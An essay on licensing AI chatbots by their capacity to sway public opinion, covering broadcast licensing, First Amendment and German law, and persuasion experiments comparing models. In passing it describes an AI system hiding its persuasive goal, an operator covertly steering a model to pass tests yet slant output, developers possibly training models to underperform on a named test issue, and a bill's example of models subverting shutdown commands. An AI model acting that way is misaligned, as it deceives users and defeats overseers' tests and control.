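# Licensing AI systems by their capacity to shape public opinion

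## What a licence for persuasive AI would involve

A licence for persuasive AI would require a system that can move public opinion to have government permission to operate, as a television station does. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to endorsing this in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government could license AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman answered that a model able to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" would be a good threshold. He made clear that he was only giving his opinion, and he also named models that could help create new biological agents.

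Experiments have since made the idea less hypothetical. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults hold a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among participants who saw no disclosure about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale during the conversation. That is a lot for two to six turns, although the researchers chose the 60 issues because earlier work had found people relatively easy to persuade on them.

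### How a licence differs from other rules

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to the licence, let it expire or revoke it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article on common proposals for regulating AI, distinguishes licensing from registration by how much work the government does. Officials review and deliberate before they grant a licence, while registration mostly tells them who is doing what. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, requires researchers to register clinical trials and publishes the register.

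Filing resembles registration in that a provider submits its service to an authority, which records it. If the service may not launch until the authority accepts the filing, the requirement works like a licence, whatever its name. This matters when interpreting China's filing system for AI services that can sway public opinion. Pesticide "registration" in the United States also works like a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product.

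Disclosure rules leave a system on the market but require that users be given information about it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label of this kind and found that it made no practical difference, as opinion still moved by 13.1 points. When they also showed people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its actual instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

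In an audit, an outsider checks how a system behaves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, suggests independent audits of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* discusses, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, arguing that his use of a chatbot app had caused it.

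Congress is also considering powers to stop an AI system without licensing it. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models. Under such powers, a system can run unless the government intervenes, whereas a licensing law would keep it from starting until the government approved it.

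The Trump administration has avoided licensing. Section 3(c) of its 2 June 2026 order on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Some Democrats favour licensing. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a bill that would in effect create federal permits for advanced AI work. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of the dangerous capabilities that a new agency would deal with, but does not mention persuasion.

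### How the United States licenses broadcasters

The broadcast model dates from the Radio Act of 1927, in which Congress set the standard that a broadcaster must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress kept this standard in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license stations. The usual justification is spectrum scarcity, meaning that more people want frequencies than can have them. In a notice to broadcasters in May 2026, the FCC (2026) said that newspapers and online streamers may operate without any regard for the public interest, but nobody may broadcast without a federal licence.

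An applicant for a broadcast licence first asks for a construction permit. According to the FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting*, the applicant must show that it is qualified and that its signal will not cause objectionable interference, and it then usually has three years to build the station and apply for the licence. Justia's *Broadcast Licensing Procedures & Legal Requirements* notes that companies with more than 20 percent foreign ownership generally cannot get a licence. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* caps each licence term at eight years. Until the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the caps were five years for television and seven for radio (Federal Register, 1997).

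At the end of the term, the FCC must decide whether the station has served the public interest and whether it has committed serious violations or a pattern of smaller ones. It can renew the licence for a full term, renew it for a shorter term, add conditions or send the application to a hearing. It sent one radio station's renewal to a hearing after one of its contestants died in a contest the station ran. It can also demand that a licensee apply for renewal early, as it did with ABC's stations in April 2026.

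In the meantime, the licensee must give rival political candidates equal opportunities and publish lists of the programmes in which it covered local issues. It may not distort the news or broadcast hoaxes. The law forbids the FCC to censor, but the FCC cites court rulings that its power to license in the public interest includes a power to judge a station's programming, so the line between oversight and censorship has never been very clear.

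The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks such as CBS, NBC, ABC or Fox, though a network needs a licence for each station it owns. A company can therefore make programmes for the whole country without a licence.

### The parts of a licensing scheme

Any scheme of this kind has to settle five things. The last column gives examples of what a law might say about chatbots.

| Part | What it settles | For a television station | For a chatbot provider |
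|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Why the state may demand permission at all | Scarce public frequencies | Some other reason, such as the system's influence on opinion |
| Trigger | Who needs a licence | Anyone who broadcasts | Providers whose system passes a set level of persuasiveness or use |
| Award | Who gets one, and on what showing | One licensee per channel in each area | Every provider that passes a safety review, or a limited number |
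| Conditions | What the holder must do | Equal opportunities for candidates, lists of local-issue programmes | Telling users about a persuasive purpose, opening system prompts to auditors |
| Renewal and withdrawal | How the permission ends | Review at least every eight years | Review after a fixed term or a major change to the model |

The trigger would be much harder to apply to chatbots than to stations, which either transmit or don't. A chatbot provider would get a test score that depends on what the test asks the model to do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* makes the related point that a crash test works as an approval standard because it imitates real crashes, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate.

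Renewal is also difficult because providers often update deployed models, and an update can change a model's behaviour. Requiring fresh approval for every update would delay repairs, but without any such requirement, licences would soon cover systems the regulator had never examined.

Refusing a licence to a chatbot would also leave the public with one service fewer, because it would free no frequency for another applicant. When the FCC turns down a broadcaster, by contrast, it can give the frequency to someone else, and the audience still has a station.

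### Who would hold the licence

In broadcasting, the licence is held by the last organisation between the content and the audience. For a political chatbot, at least three parties could hold it: the developer that trained the model, the company that deploys it in a product, and the campaign that uses it to persuade people. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

Licensing developers would be the easiest scheme to administer. Altman told the senators that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this made them easier to watch. But the developer does not control everything its model says. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes how an operator could add a steering term to a model's computation while it generates text. The trained parameters would stay the same, and the system would behave normally on most subjects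 but shift its framing on chosen political topics. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a model could pass every test at the developer's office and still reach the public with a slant. Developers lose control altogether of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The deploying company is the closest equivalent to a broadcast station, since it writes the system prompt and runs the service. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham took roughly this approach. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the bill would have required "dominant" platform companies, including providers of generative AI, to obtain a licence to operate, and their top executives to certify compliance every year.

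A licence could also apply to campaigns, which would put the duty on the people who want the votes. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment ran on a general-purpose model, and instructions to argue for a stated position made it an advocate. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) points out that campaigns can now use automated systems instead of human canvassers for this kind of outreach. Licensing campaigns would also come closest to requiring a permit for political speech, and so to prior restraint, a government ban or permission requirement that applies before anyone has spoken. I suspect the practical problem would be that campaigns are numerous and many disappear after polling day, a familiar difficulty in election law.

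### What the trigger could measure

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This includes rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by deception.

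A law aimed only at manipulation would have the advantage of leaving honest argument alone, but real cases can combine the two. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was told to use facts and evidence, as an honest advocate would, but also to hide its goal. A regulator also cannot rely on users to report manipulation, because they may not notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models told to hide their intent had a persuasion rate of 40.7%, which was 20.5 percentage points lower than without that instruction, but the concealment made the attempt very hard for participants to notice.

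Whichever kind of persuasion the law covers, it must also say what to measure. One option is ability, or how far a system can move people when it tries. The standard measure is the persuasive effect: the average difference in opinion between people exposed to a message or conversation and a comparison group that was not. (The 12.6 points above are a before-and-after change within one group, which is a slightly different thing.)

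Some models refuse manipulative tasks, which lowers their scores without showing that they lack the skill. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore calculate two scores. The first counts refusals as zero and describes the model as the public encounters it. The second leaves refusals out and describes how the model performs on the tasks it attempts. A regulator would want the first score if it were worried about what a company's product does today, and the second if it were worried about somebody removing the model's restraints.

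Reach is the number or share of people who use a system or see its output. It does not measure how persuasive the system is. The Warren-Graham bill relied on size, with thresholds for monthly active users and annual sales. Size is far easier to measure than persuasion, but a size threshold would cover a bland chatbot with a huge audience and miss a very persuasive one that a campaign aimed at a few thousand undecided voters.

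### The case for a licence and the case against it

Supporters can argue first that this influence is hard to see. A chatbot talks to each user in private, so neither journalists nor rival campaigns can hear what it tells people, and labelling it as AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. Lawsuits are poorly suited to the problem because a voter whose opinion has shifted by a few points has no obvious injury to sue over, even if many such shifts together decide an election. Market pressure may not help either. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), which argues for regulating AI companions before they reach the market, observes that a company that makes its product less addictive loses users to competitors that do not. A company that limited its chatbot's persuasiveness could lose users in the same way. At the 2023 hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said he was scared by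 the prospect of a few companies shaping beliefs with data that the public knows nothing about. A licence would require those companies to show their evidence before releasing a system to the public and again at each renewal.

Opponents can reply that licensing would also give the government power over public opinion. Every administration has a stake in what voters believe, and its officials would decide which systems may influence them. The media historian Michael Socolow, in The Fulcrum's *The limits of free speech protections in American broadcasting*, recounts how FCC chairmen of both parties pressured the networks, which changed what they aired because they feared for the licences of the stations they owned. Good arguments also persuade, so a trigger based on persuasion could catch an accurate, well-informed chatbot before one that lies unconvincingly. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment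 Protects AI* (2026) bases its legal objection on Americans' right to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whether or not a human wrote the text. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) holds that competition among chatbots and other sources can deal with most of the risks from their content, and that licensing would damage this competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that a scheme would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to set up, and that it might leave the market to a handful of rich companies, the concentration that worried Marcus.

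## The legal grounds for licensing an influential medium

American courts let the government license television stations, though not newspapers, mainly because frequencies are scarce and programmes enter the home. German judges have relied on broadcasting's power over opinion. An AI licence would have to rest on one of these grounds or on a new one, and in the United States it would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

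### The shortage of frequencies

When two nearby stations use the same frequency, listeners can understand neither. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, thought that at least 400 of the country's 732 stations would have to close. Justice Felix Frankfurter based his legal argument on this problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The networks had challenged FCC rules that denied licences to stations with certain network arrangements. Frankfurter replied that radio, unlike other means of expression, "inherently is not available to all", so the government had to turn some applicants away. Refusing a licence on valid public-interest grounds therefore did not deny free speech. He added that the case would have been "wholly different" if Congress had let the FCC choose applicants by their political, economic or social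 views.

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FCC order that a Pennsylvania radio station give the writer Fred Cook time to reply to an attack it had broadcast on him. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licences but there are only 10 frequencies, all 100 have the same right to a licence, so none of them has a constitutional right to keep a frequency to himself. Since the government could have made licensees share their frequencies by the day or the week, it could take the smaller step of making them give reply time.

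In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court noted that the FCC had not stopped a station from carrying a programme or publishing its own views, and said that doing so would raise more serious First Amendment issues. Even for a scarce medium, the ruling therefore mainly supports measures that add voices, so it offers less support for refusing a chatbot a licence, which would remove one.

AI does not seem scarce in the relevant sense. Advanced models need chips, electricity and a lot of money, but one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's. The economist Ronald Coase had already challenged the broader idea of scarcity in 1959, writing that land, labour and capital are also scarce and are usually allocated by price. He saw no clear reason why the FCC should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi firm or a broadcaster (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost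 Economics*, 2023). The FCC began to auction many licences in the 1990s, and Jamison (2026), in *The Government Shouldn't License Speech*, would auction broadcast frequencies as well, without content obligations.

Berresford (2005), an FCC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, applied Coase's point to the press in *The Scarcity Rationale For Regulating Traditional Broadcasting*. The United States rationed newsprint during and after the Second World War, and some publications seem to have had to cut back or close. The government still did not make the surviving papers give space to the writers who had lost theirs. A similar shortage of AI chips might justify rationing them, but rationing chips is very different from supervising what chatbots tell people.

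*Red Lion* also relied on the advantages of established broadcasters, an argument that only partly fits AI. By August 1968, broadcasters had taken or applied for every commercial VHF television channel in the 100 largest markets, but 84 of the 297 UHF channels were still free. The Supreme Court upheld the rules anyway, partly because established stations had experience, loyal audiences and network ties that newcomers could not easily match. ChatGPT arguably has similar advantages, but the Court traced those of broadcasters to the government's original choice of licensees, and no government chose OpenAI. In a footnote, the Court left undecided two wider arguments: that economic scarcity might justify regulation in place of technical scarcity, and that Congress might act against "those who sit astride the channels of communication". An AI licence would need something like the second argument.

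Broadcasting's *Decline and Fall of the Fairness Doctrine* (1987) reported that the FCC had voted unanimously to abolish the doctrine, from which Cook's right of reply had come. The agency wrote in its decision that it no longer believed broadcast outlets were scarce. The D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) upheld the repeal as a reasonable policy choice without deciding the constitutional question, so *Red Lion* remained in force.

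Some people at the FCC continued to defend the old view that frequencies were scarce. An FCC statement filed under Commissioner Susan Ness cited as evidence the hundreds of "pirate" broadcasters, who said they had no reasonable access to the airwaves. Benjamin (2002), in the *Duke Law Journal*, argued that no rationale other than scarcity justifies constraints on spectrum but not on print.

The Supreme Court has never applied this reasoning to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it considered a Florida law that gave political candidates free space to answer a newspaper's attacks. The justices described at length the complaint that a few owners controlled what the public could read, then unanimously struck down the law without mentioning *Red Lion*. If the number of outlets alone had mattered, newspapers would have had a weaker case against regulation than broadcasters. Berresford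 calculated that by 2003 the country had about 1,460 daily papers and roughly ten times as many broadcast stations.

### A medium that enters the home

Pervasiveness became a separate ground in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). A New York radio station had played George Carlin's monologue about swear words at two in the afternoon, and a man who heard it with his young son complained. The Court let the FCC act against the station because broadcasting had a "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life and reached children too young to read. The FCC had put the complaint in the station's file, where it could count against the station if more complaints arrived, but had not taken away the licence.

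A chatbot usually answers someone who has opened it and typed a question, so it seems more like the internet than like radio. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against indecent material online. The Court found that users seldom came across such material by accident, and it refused to treat the internet as scarce or as "invasive" as broadcasting. AI text is more like radio when it appears unasked, for instance above search results. Even then, *Pacifica* was about coarse language at an hour when children were listening, and a station could comply by waiting until late evening. I doubt that anyone would propose restricting political arguments, such as one about income tax, to late evening.

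Child protection remains a plausible ground for regulating AI. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check users' ages. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that the decision also supports accounts, age checks and parental controls for chatbots. These measures would apply to a chatbot regardless of how persuasive it was, and adults could still use it.

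### Influence as a ground in Germany

In 1961 the German Federal Constitutional Court, much like the Americans, justified special rules for broadcasting by the shortage of frequencies and the high cost of running a station. Twenty years later it held that legislators would have to regulate private broadcasting even if both obstacles disappeared, because nobody could count on the market alone to produce a range of opinion. In later rulings the court has pointed to broadcasting's *Breitenwirkung* (wide effect), *Aktualität* (topicality) and *Suggestivkraft* (suggestive power). Television reaches a very large audience, can report events as they happen, and combines words with sound and moving pictures, which makes its information seem authentic.

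The German court starts from a different idea of broadcasting freedom, which it says exists to help the public form opinions. The legislature therefore has a duty to organise the medium so that no one group dominates it. That includes the government, so the bodies that license private stations must keep their distance from it. The European Convention on Human Rights also expressly lets states license broadcasters, within limits set by the European Court of Human Rights.

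This ground comes closest to a persuasion trigger because the reason for regulating is the medium's effect on opinion. Chatbots would easily satisfy parts of it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) cites a July 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults and 74% of those under 30 used AI to find information. A chatbot that searches the web is also topical. Suggestive power is less straightforward, since the German court derived it largely from sound and pictures. A text chatbot has neither, and persuades by answering the user's particular doubts. The court has shown some interest in such tailoring. When it upheld the household broadcasting fee in 2018, it warned that algorithms can fit content to people's leanings and so reinforce their existing opinions.

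The German doctrine, however, only partly supports licensing AI systems by a persuasion score. It covers the medium as a whole, regardless of how persuasive each station is, and where German law exempts small services, it does so by audience size. The doctrine's purpose is to keep opinion diverse, so a German legislator could use it to argue that chatbots should present a range of views, but would have more trouble explaining why only the system with the highest score needs a license.

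American judges have occasionally spoken similarly. In a 1968 case about cigarette advertising, a federal appeals court worried about the "subliminal impact of this pervasive propaganda", and the Supreme Court quoted the passage with approval in 1973. In the 1973 case, however, Justice William Douglas quoted a law professor's complaint about the "hysterical overestimation of media power".

The clearest refusal to treat a medium's influence as grounds for regulating it came in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1986), which concerned pages of text sent over television signals. The FCC had reasoned that the rules for broadcasters assumed that sound and pictures had a special power, which text lacked. As Berresford recounts, the D.C. Circuit would not make "the very effectiveness of speech" a reason to protect it less. The judges said the Supreme Court had relied entirely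 on the physical scarcity of frequencies to justify regulating broadcasters.

American courts mostly read the First Amendment as a limit on government, whereas the German court reads its constitution as also requiring government to keep debate open. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the state may restrict some speakers to "enhance the relative voice of others", and it did so again in 2024. If Congress wrote the German reasoning into the preamble of an AI licensing law, it would probably help the law's opponents.

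### Permission before speech

English law required publishers to get a censor's approval until 1695, and American courts have been hostile to similar requirements. To stop a particular publication in advance, the government must show that it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A regulator could hardly meet that standard with evidence that a chatbot moves opinion by several points.

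However, a licensing scheme is a milder kind of prior restraint, and courts sometimes allow it. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour government approval of advanced models, list four safeguards that such a scheme needs in *Governing AI R&D*. The standards must be clear, decisions must be prompt, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

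Several of these safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure made the exhibitor go to court and prove his case, with no assurance of a quick ruling. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city had given its mayor unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper vending boxes. The Court let the newspaper challenge the law without applying for a permit. A publisher that must keep returning to the mayor for permits has a reason to soften its coverage, even if the mayor never threatens it.

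A numerical persuasion threshold would do fairly well under *Lakewood*, because a rule such as "fail if the measured effect exceeds this number" leaves officials less discretion than the public-interest standard for broadcasters. But someone would still choose the number, the political issues in the test and the participants. The prompt decision that *Freedman* requires would also be difficult in practice, since an experiment with thousands of voters takes time and the company would be waiting for the result with a finished model.

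Even with good procedures, a licensing scheme needs an acceptable purpose. If a law targets the content of speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, faces an easier test. Mark and Scher think licensing could pass even strict scrutiny if it kept models from helping people build biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

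Mark and Scher's argument is much weaker for political persuasion. With a biological weapon, the state can point to a dangerous act that follows the words. With persuasion, the state wants to prevent an adult from hearing an argument and changing her mind, which she is entitled to do. Mark and Scher themselves say no precedent treats misinformation as a sufficient reason to restrict speech.

A persuasion threshold may not be content-neutral, even if it applies equally to left and right, as supporters could argue. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), a Georgia county could charge up to $1,000 a day for a parade permit and adjust the fee to the expected cost of policing the crowd. The Supreme Court held that a fee based on how listeners react is not content-neutral. A persuasion threshold would also make the need for a licence depend on listeners' reactions, although it would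 measure agreement instead of anger.

The Supreme Court has also ruled on a licence to persuade. Texas required paid union organisers to obtain a licence before asking workers to join, and in the 1940s it arrested a union leader, R. J. Thomas, who had addressed oil workers without one. As Barthold recounts, the Court struck down the requirement in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), partly because it infringed the workers' right to hear him.

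### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These precedents protect human speakers and their audiences, and a government could try to avoid them by arguing that a chatbot's output is not speech. The Supreme Court had never ruled on that question when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. It had come closest in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The majority said that choosing and ranking other people's posts is expressive activity. But it sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, and it did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide what is hateful.

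Judge Anne Conway took up Barrett's question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over a teenager's death. In 2025 she denied the company's request to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The case later settled, so her doubts remain one trial judge's view at an early stage. According to Barthold, the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok also relied on Barrett's opinion in 2025, but both cases concerned social media.

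Barthold, who makes TechFreedom's case for protecting AI output, thinks Conway was plainly wrong. Barthold first appeals to the rights of readers, citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because it burdened the recipient's rights. Barthold adds that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and write guardrails. People treated Google as responsible in 2024 when its image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. On this view, no human needs to have picked the exact words, just as Jackson Pollock did not need to know where every drop of paint would land.

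Thayer draws the opposite conclusion from the same cases. *Moody* left open the status of systems that mainly respond to their users, as chatbots do. Thayer also relies on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that concerns about data collection were enough to justify a law forcing the sale of TikTok. That ruling would help a legislature license chatbots to protect personal data, but the licensing requirement would have to be triggered by how a system handles data. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues more broadly that AI outputs are not protected speech, because neither the machine nor the company that built it is communicating a message of its own.

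Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, but not to give the model rights as a speaker. They accept that listeners have rights, but note that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it. They also think that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are probably unprotected, because they instruct a machine and do not express ideas between people. A government might therefore argue that it was licensing only the weights. That would be hard to defend if the licence depended on a test of how the model's words affected people's opinions.

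I find the middle position the most plausible, but it creates a problem for a persuasion licence, because the free-speech claim is strongest for the kind of chatbot the licence is mainly meant to control. When a campaign instructs a chatbot to argue for its tax policy, a person has chosen the message and the chatbot delivers it, much as a hired canvasser would. The claim is weakest for a companion chatbot that improvises with a lonely user, since it isn't delivering anyone's message.

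### Licensing speech because it works

People write, canvass and advertise in order to change minds, so a licensing requirement triggered by persuasiveness would apply to them once they succeeded. It would also discourage developers from improving their systems' arguments, because a model that found better evidence for its claims might cross the threshold. In 1986, the D.C. Circuit refused to penalise effectiveness, a position that fits this objection almost exactly.

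Supporters' best reply is that licensing targets concentrated power and covert manipulation, and that persuasion is only a warning sign. The Supreme Court has some sympathy with the worry about concentrated power. In *Red Lion* it quoted an earlier antitrust ruling, which said that press freedom does not protect private interests that repress the freedom of others. In the 1990s it allowed Congress to make cable companies carry local television stations, largely because a cable company controlled the wire into the home and could cut the stations off.

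A chatbot company has less control than that, because its users can open a rival service in another tab. The comparison would be more convincing if one assistant came built into most phones and answered most political questions. *Tornillo* would still be an obstacle, because the Court struck down the Florida law even though many cities had only one newspaper. A persuasion test would also be the wrong measure, because a company's power depends on its market share and its control over access. This argument supports using antitrust law, or perhaps a licence based on size.

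Covert manipulation is a better ground for licensing. The state can punish fraud and misleading advertisements with little constitutional difficulty. It has less freedom in politics. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960) and a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The First Amendment can therefore protect speakers who hide their names or even tell some lies. Disclosure rules have fared better in court. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporate political spending, also upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors.

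That creates a problem for a licence, because a court applying strict scrutiny would ask whether disclosure could serve the same purpose with less interference. It probably could in part, since full disclosure roughly halved the shift in opinion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A regulator could use the same design to compare a system's effect when its purpose is hidden with its effect when people know what it is doing. The difference might be a more defensible trigger for licensing, because disclosure should reduce an honest advocate's influence less than a manipulative one's. The measure would be imperfect, since people who learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also discount its good arguments.

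## Measuring persuasion in experiments with people

A regulator can enforce a persuasion threshold only if it can measure persuasion, and the most reliable way to do that is a randomised experiment with people. Researchers have run such experiments on dozens of models, and the results give a fair idea of how well a licensing test would work.

### How an experiment produces a score

Researchers usually recruit participants through an online platform that pays people to take surveys, and start by asking for their opinion of a policy. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of two groups. People in the treatment group chat with an AI model that has instructions to argue for a position. People in the control group get a placebo, such as a chat about a neutral subject or a video that has nothing to do with politics. Afterwards everyone gives an opinion on the policy, and the researchers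 calculate:

persuasive effect = average opinion in the treatment group − average opinion in the control group

Suppose support for a policy starts at 50 on a 100-point scale in both groups, and ends at 62 in the treatment group and 52 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 10 points rather than 12, because something else moved the control group by 2 points, perhaps the news or answering the same question twice. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in any way other than their exposure to the chatbot.

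A different sample of people would have given a slightly different result. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of these differences, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

### Seven models compared

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, in August 2025, the chatbots argued for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges and against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

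Participants answered on a five-point scale, but the main results count only whether each person was on the chatbot's side. An effect of 0.20 therefore means the conversation raised the share of people on that side by 20 percentage points.

Some participants instead watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the immigration policy. The video had an effect of 0.135, while the four chatbots averaged 0.203. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault left people with a blank page in place of the video. The researchers substituted a result of 0.097 from an earlier experiment, which fell to 0.059 when they reweighted it to match their new participants. The chatbots averaged 0.136. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from the format, since people can raise objections in a conversation.

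The results for each model in the first experiment were as follows, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.224 (0.197 to 0.251) | 0.159 (0.135 to 0.183) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.209 (0.184 to 0.234) | 0.141 (0.117 to 0.165) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.190 (0.165 to 0.215) | 0.117 (0.095 to 0.139) |
| Grok 4 | 0.188 (0.163 to 0.213) | 0.127 (0.105 to 0.149) |

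By November 2025 three of the companies had newer models, and the researchers ran a second experiment in which each chatbot argued against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.187 across the two issues, GPT-5 0.156, Gemini 3 0.147 and Grok 4 0.118. Refusals hardly affected these scores, because a chatbot declined to argue its side in only one conversation.

The ranking of the companies was fairly stable, which is encouraging for comparing models, but the scores varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 0.262 when it argued for the liberal position and 0.118 when it argued for the conservative one. This difference may be due more to the participants than to the model, because the two groups started with opposite opinions and one may have been easier to persuade.

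The instructions also made a large difference. Some chatbots received a plain request to persuade, while others received an information prompt, which told them to rely on facts and evidence. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 0.174 to 0.203 and Grok 4's from 0.104 to 0.137, but it cut GPT-5's from 0.204 to 0.110. This moved GPT-5 from the most persuasive of the four models to the least.

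A company that wanted to avoid a licence would prefer the regulator to test its model with a prompt that made it less persuasive than the one a campaign would use. The regulator could try many prompts and keep the highest score. But the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so the regulator would have to test that prompt again on new participants.

### A licence threshold of 0.20

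Suppose a law required a licence for any model with an effect of at least 0.20 on the immigration question. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.224 (standard error 0.014), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.197 to 0.251. GPT-4.1 scored 0.190 (standard error 0.013), with an interval of 0.165 to 0.215. Both intervals contain 0.20, so the test cannot reliably show that Claude needs a licence and GPT-4.1 does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 have the same problem.

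The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof. If the government had to show that a model exceeded 0.20, none of the four would need a licence, but if the company had to show that its model fell below 0.20, all four would. American free-speech law points towards placing the burden on the government.

A larger experiment would narrow the intervals, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people. If the estimates stayed the same, about 30% more participants would put Claude's whole interval above 0.20, while putting GPT-4.1's whole interval below 0.20 would take about six and a half times the original number. The first experiment already had 12,988 participants, and the models closest to the threshold would always need the most participants to classify.

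Even a perfectly precise test would give results that depend on the issue being argued. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4's interval ends at 0.183, so the same model would clearly not need a licence. The law could name an issue in advance, such as college tuition, but developers could then train their models to argue badly about it.

A relative threshold might work better. The law could require a licence for any model that was more persuasive than a standard campaign video shown to similar people in the same experiment. This would account for some of the differences between issues and audiences. On immigration, however, all four models were more persuasive than the video, so this rule would probably cover almost every leading chatbot.

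### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They measured opinion on a 100-point scale, so their results are not directly comparable with the shares above.

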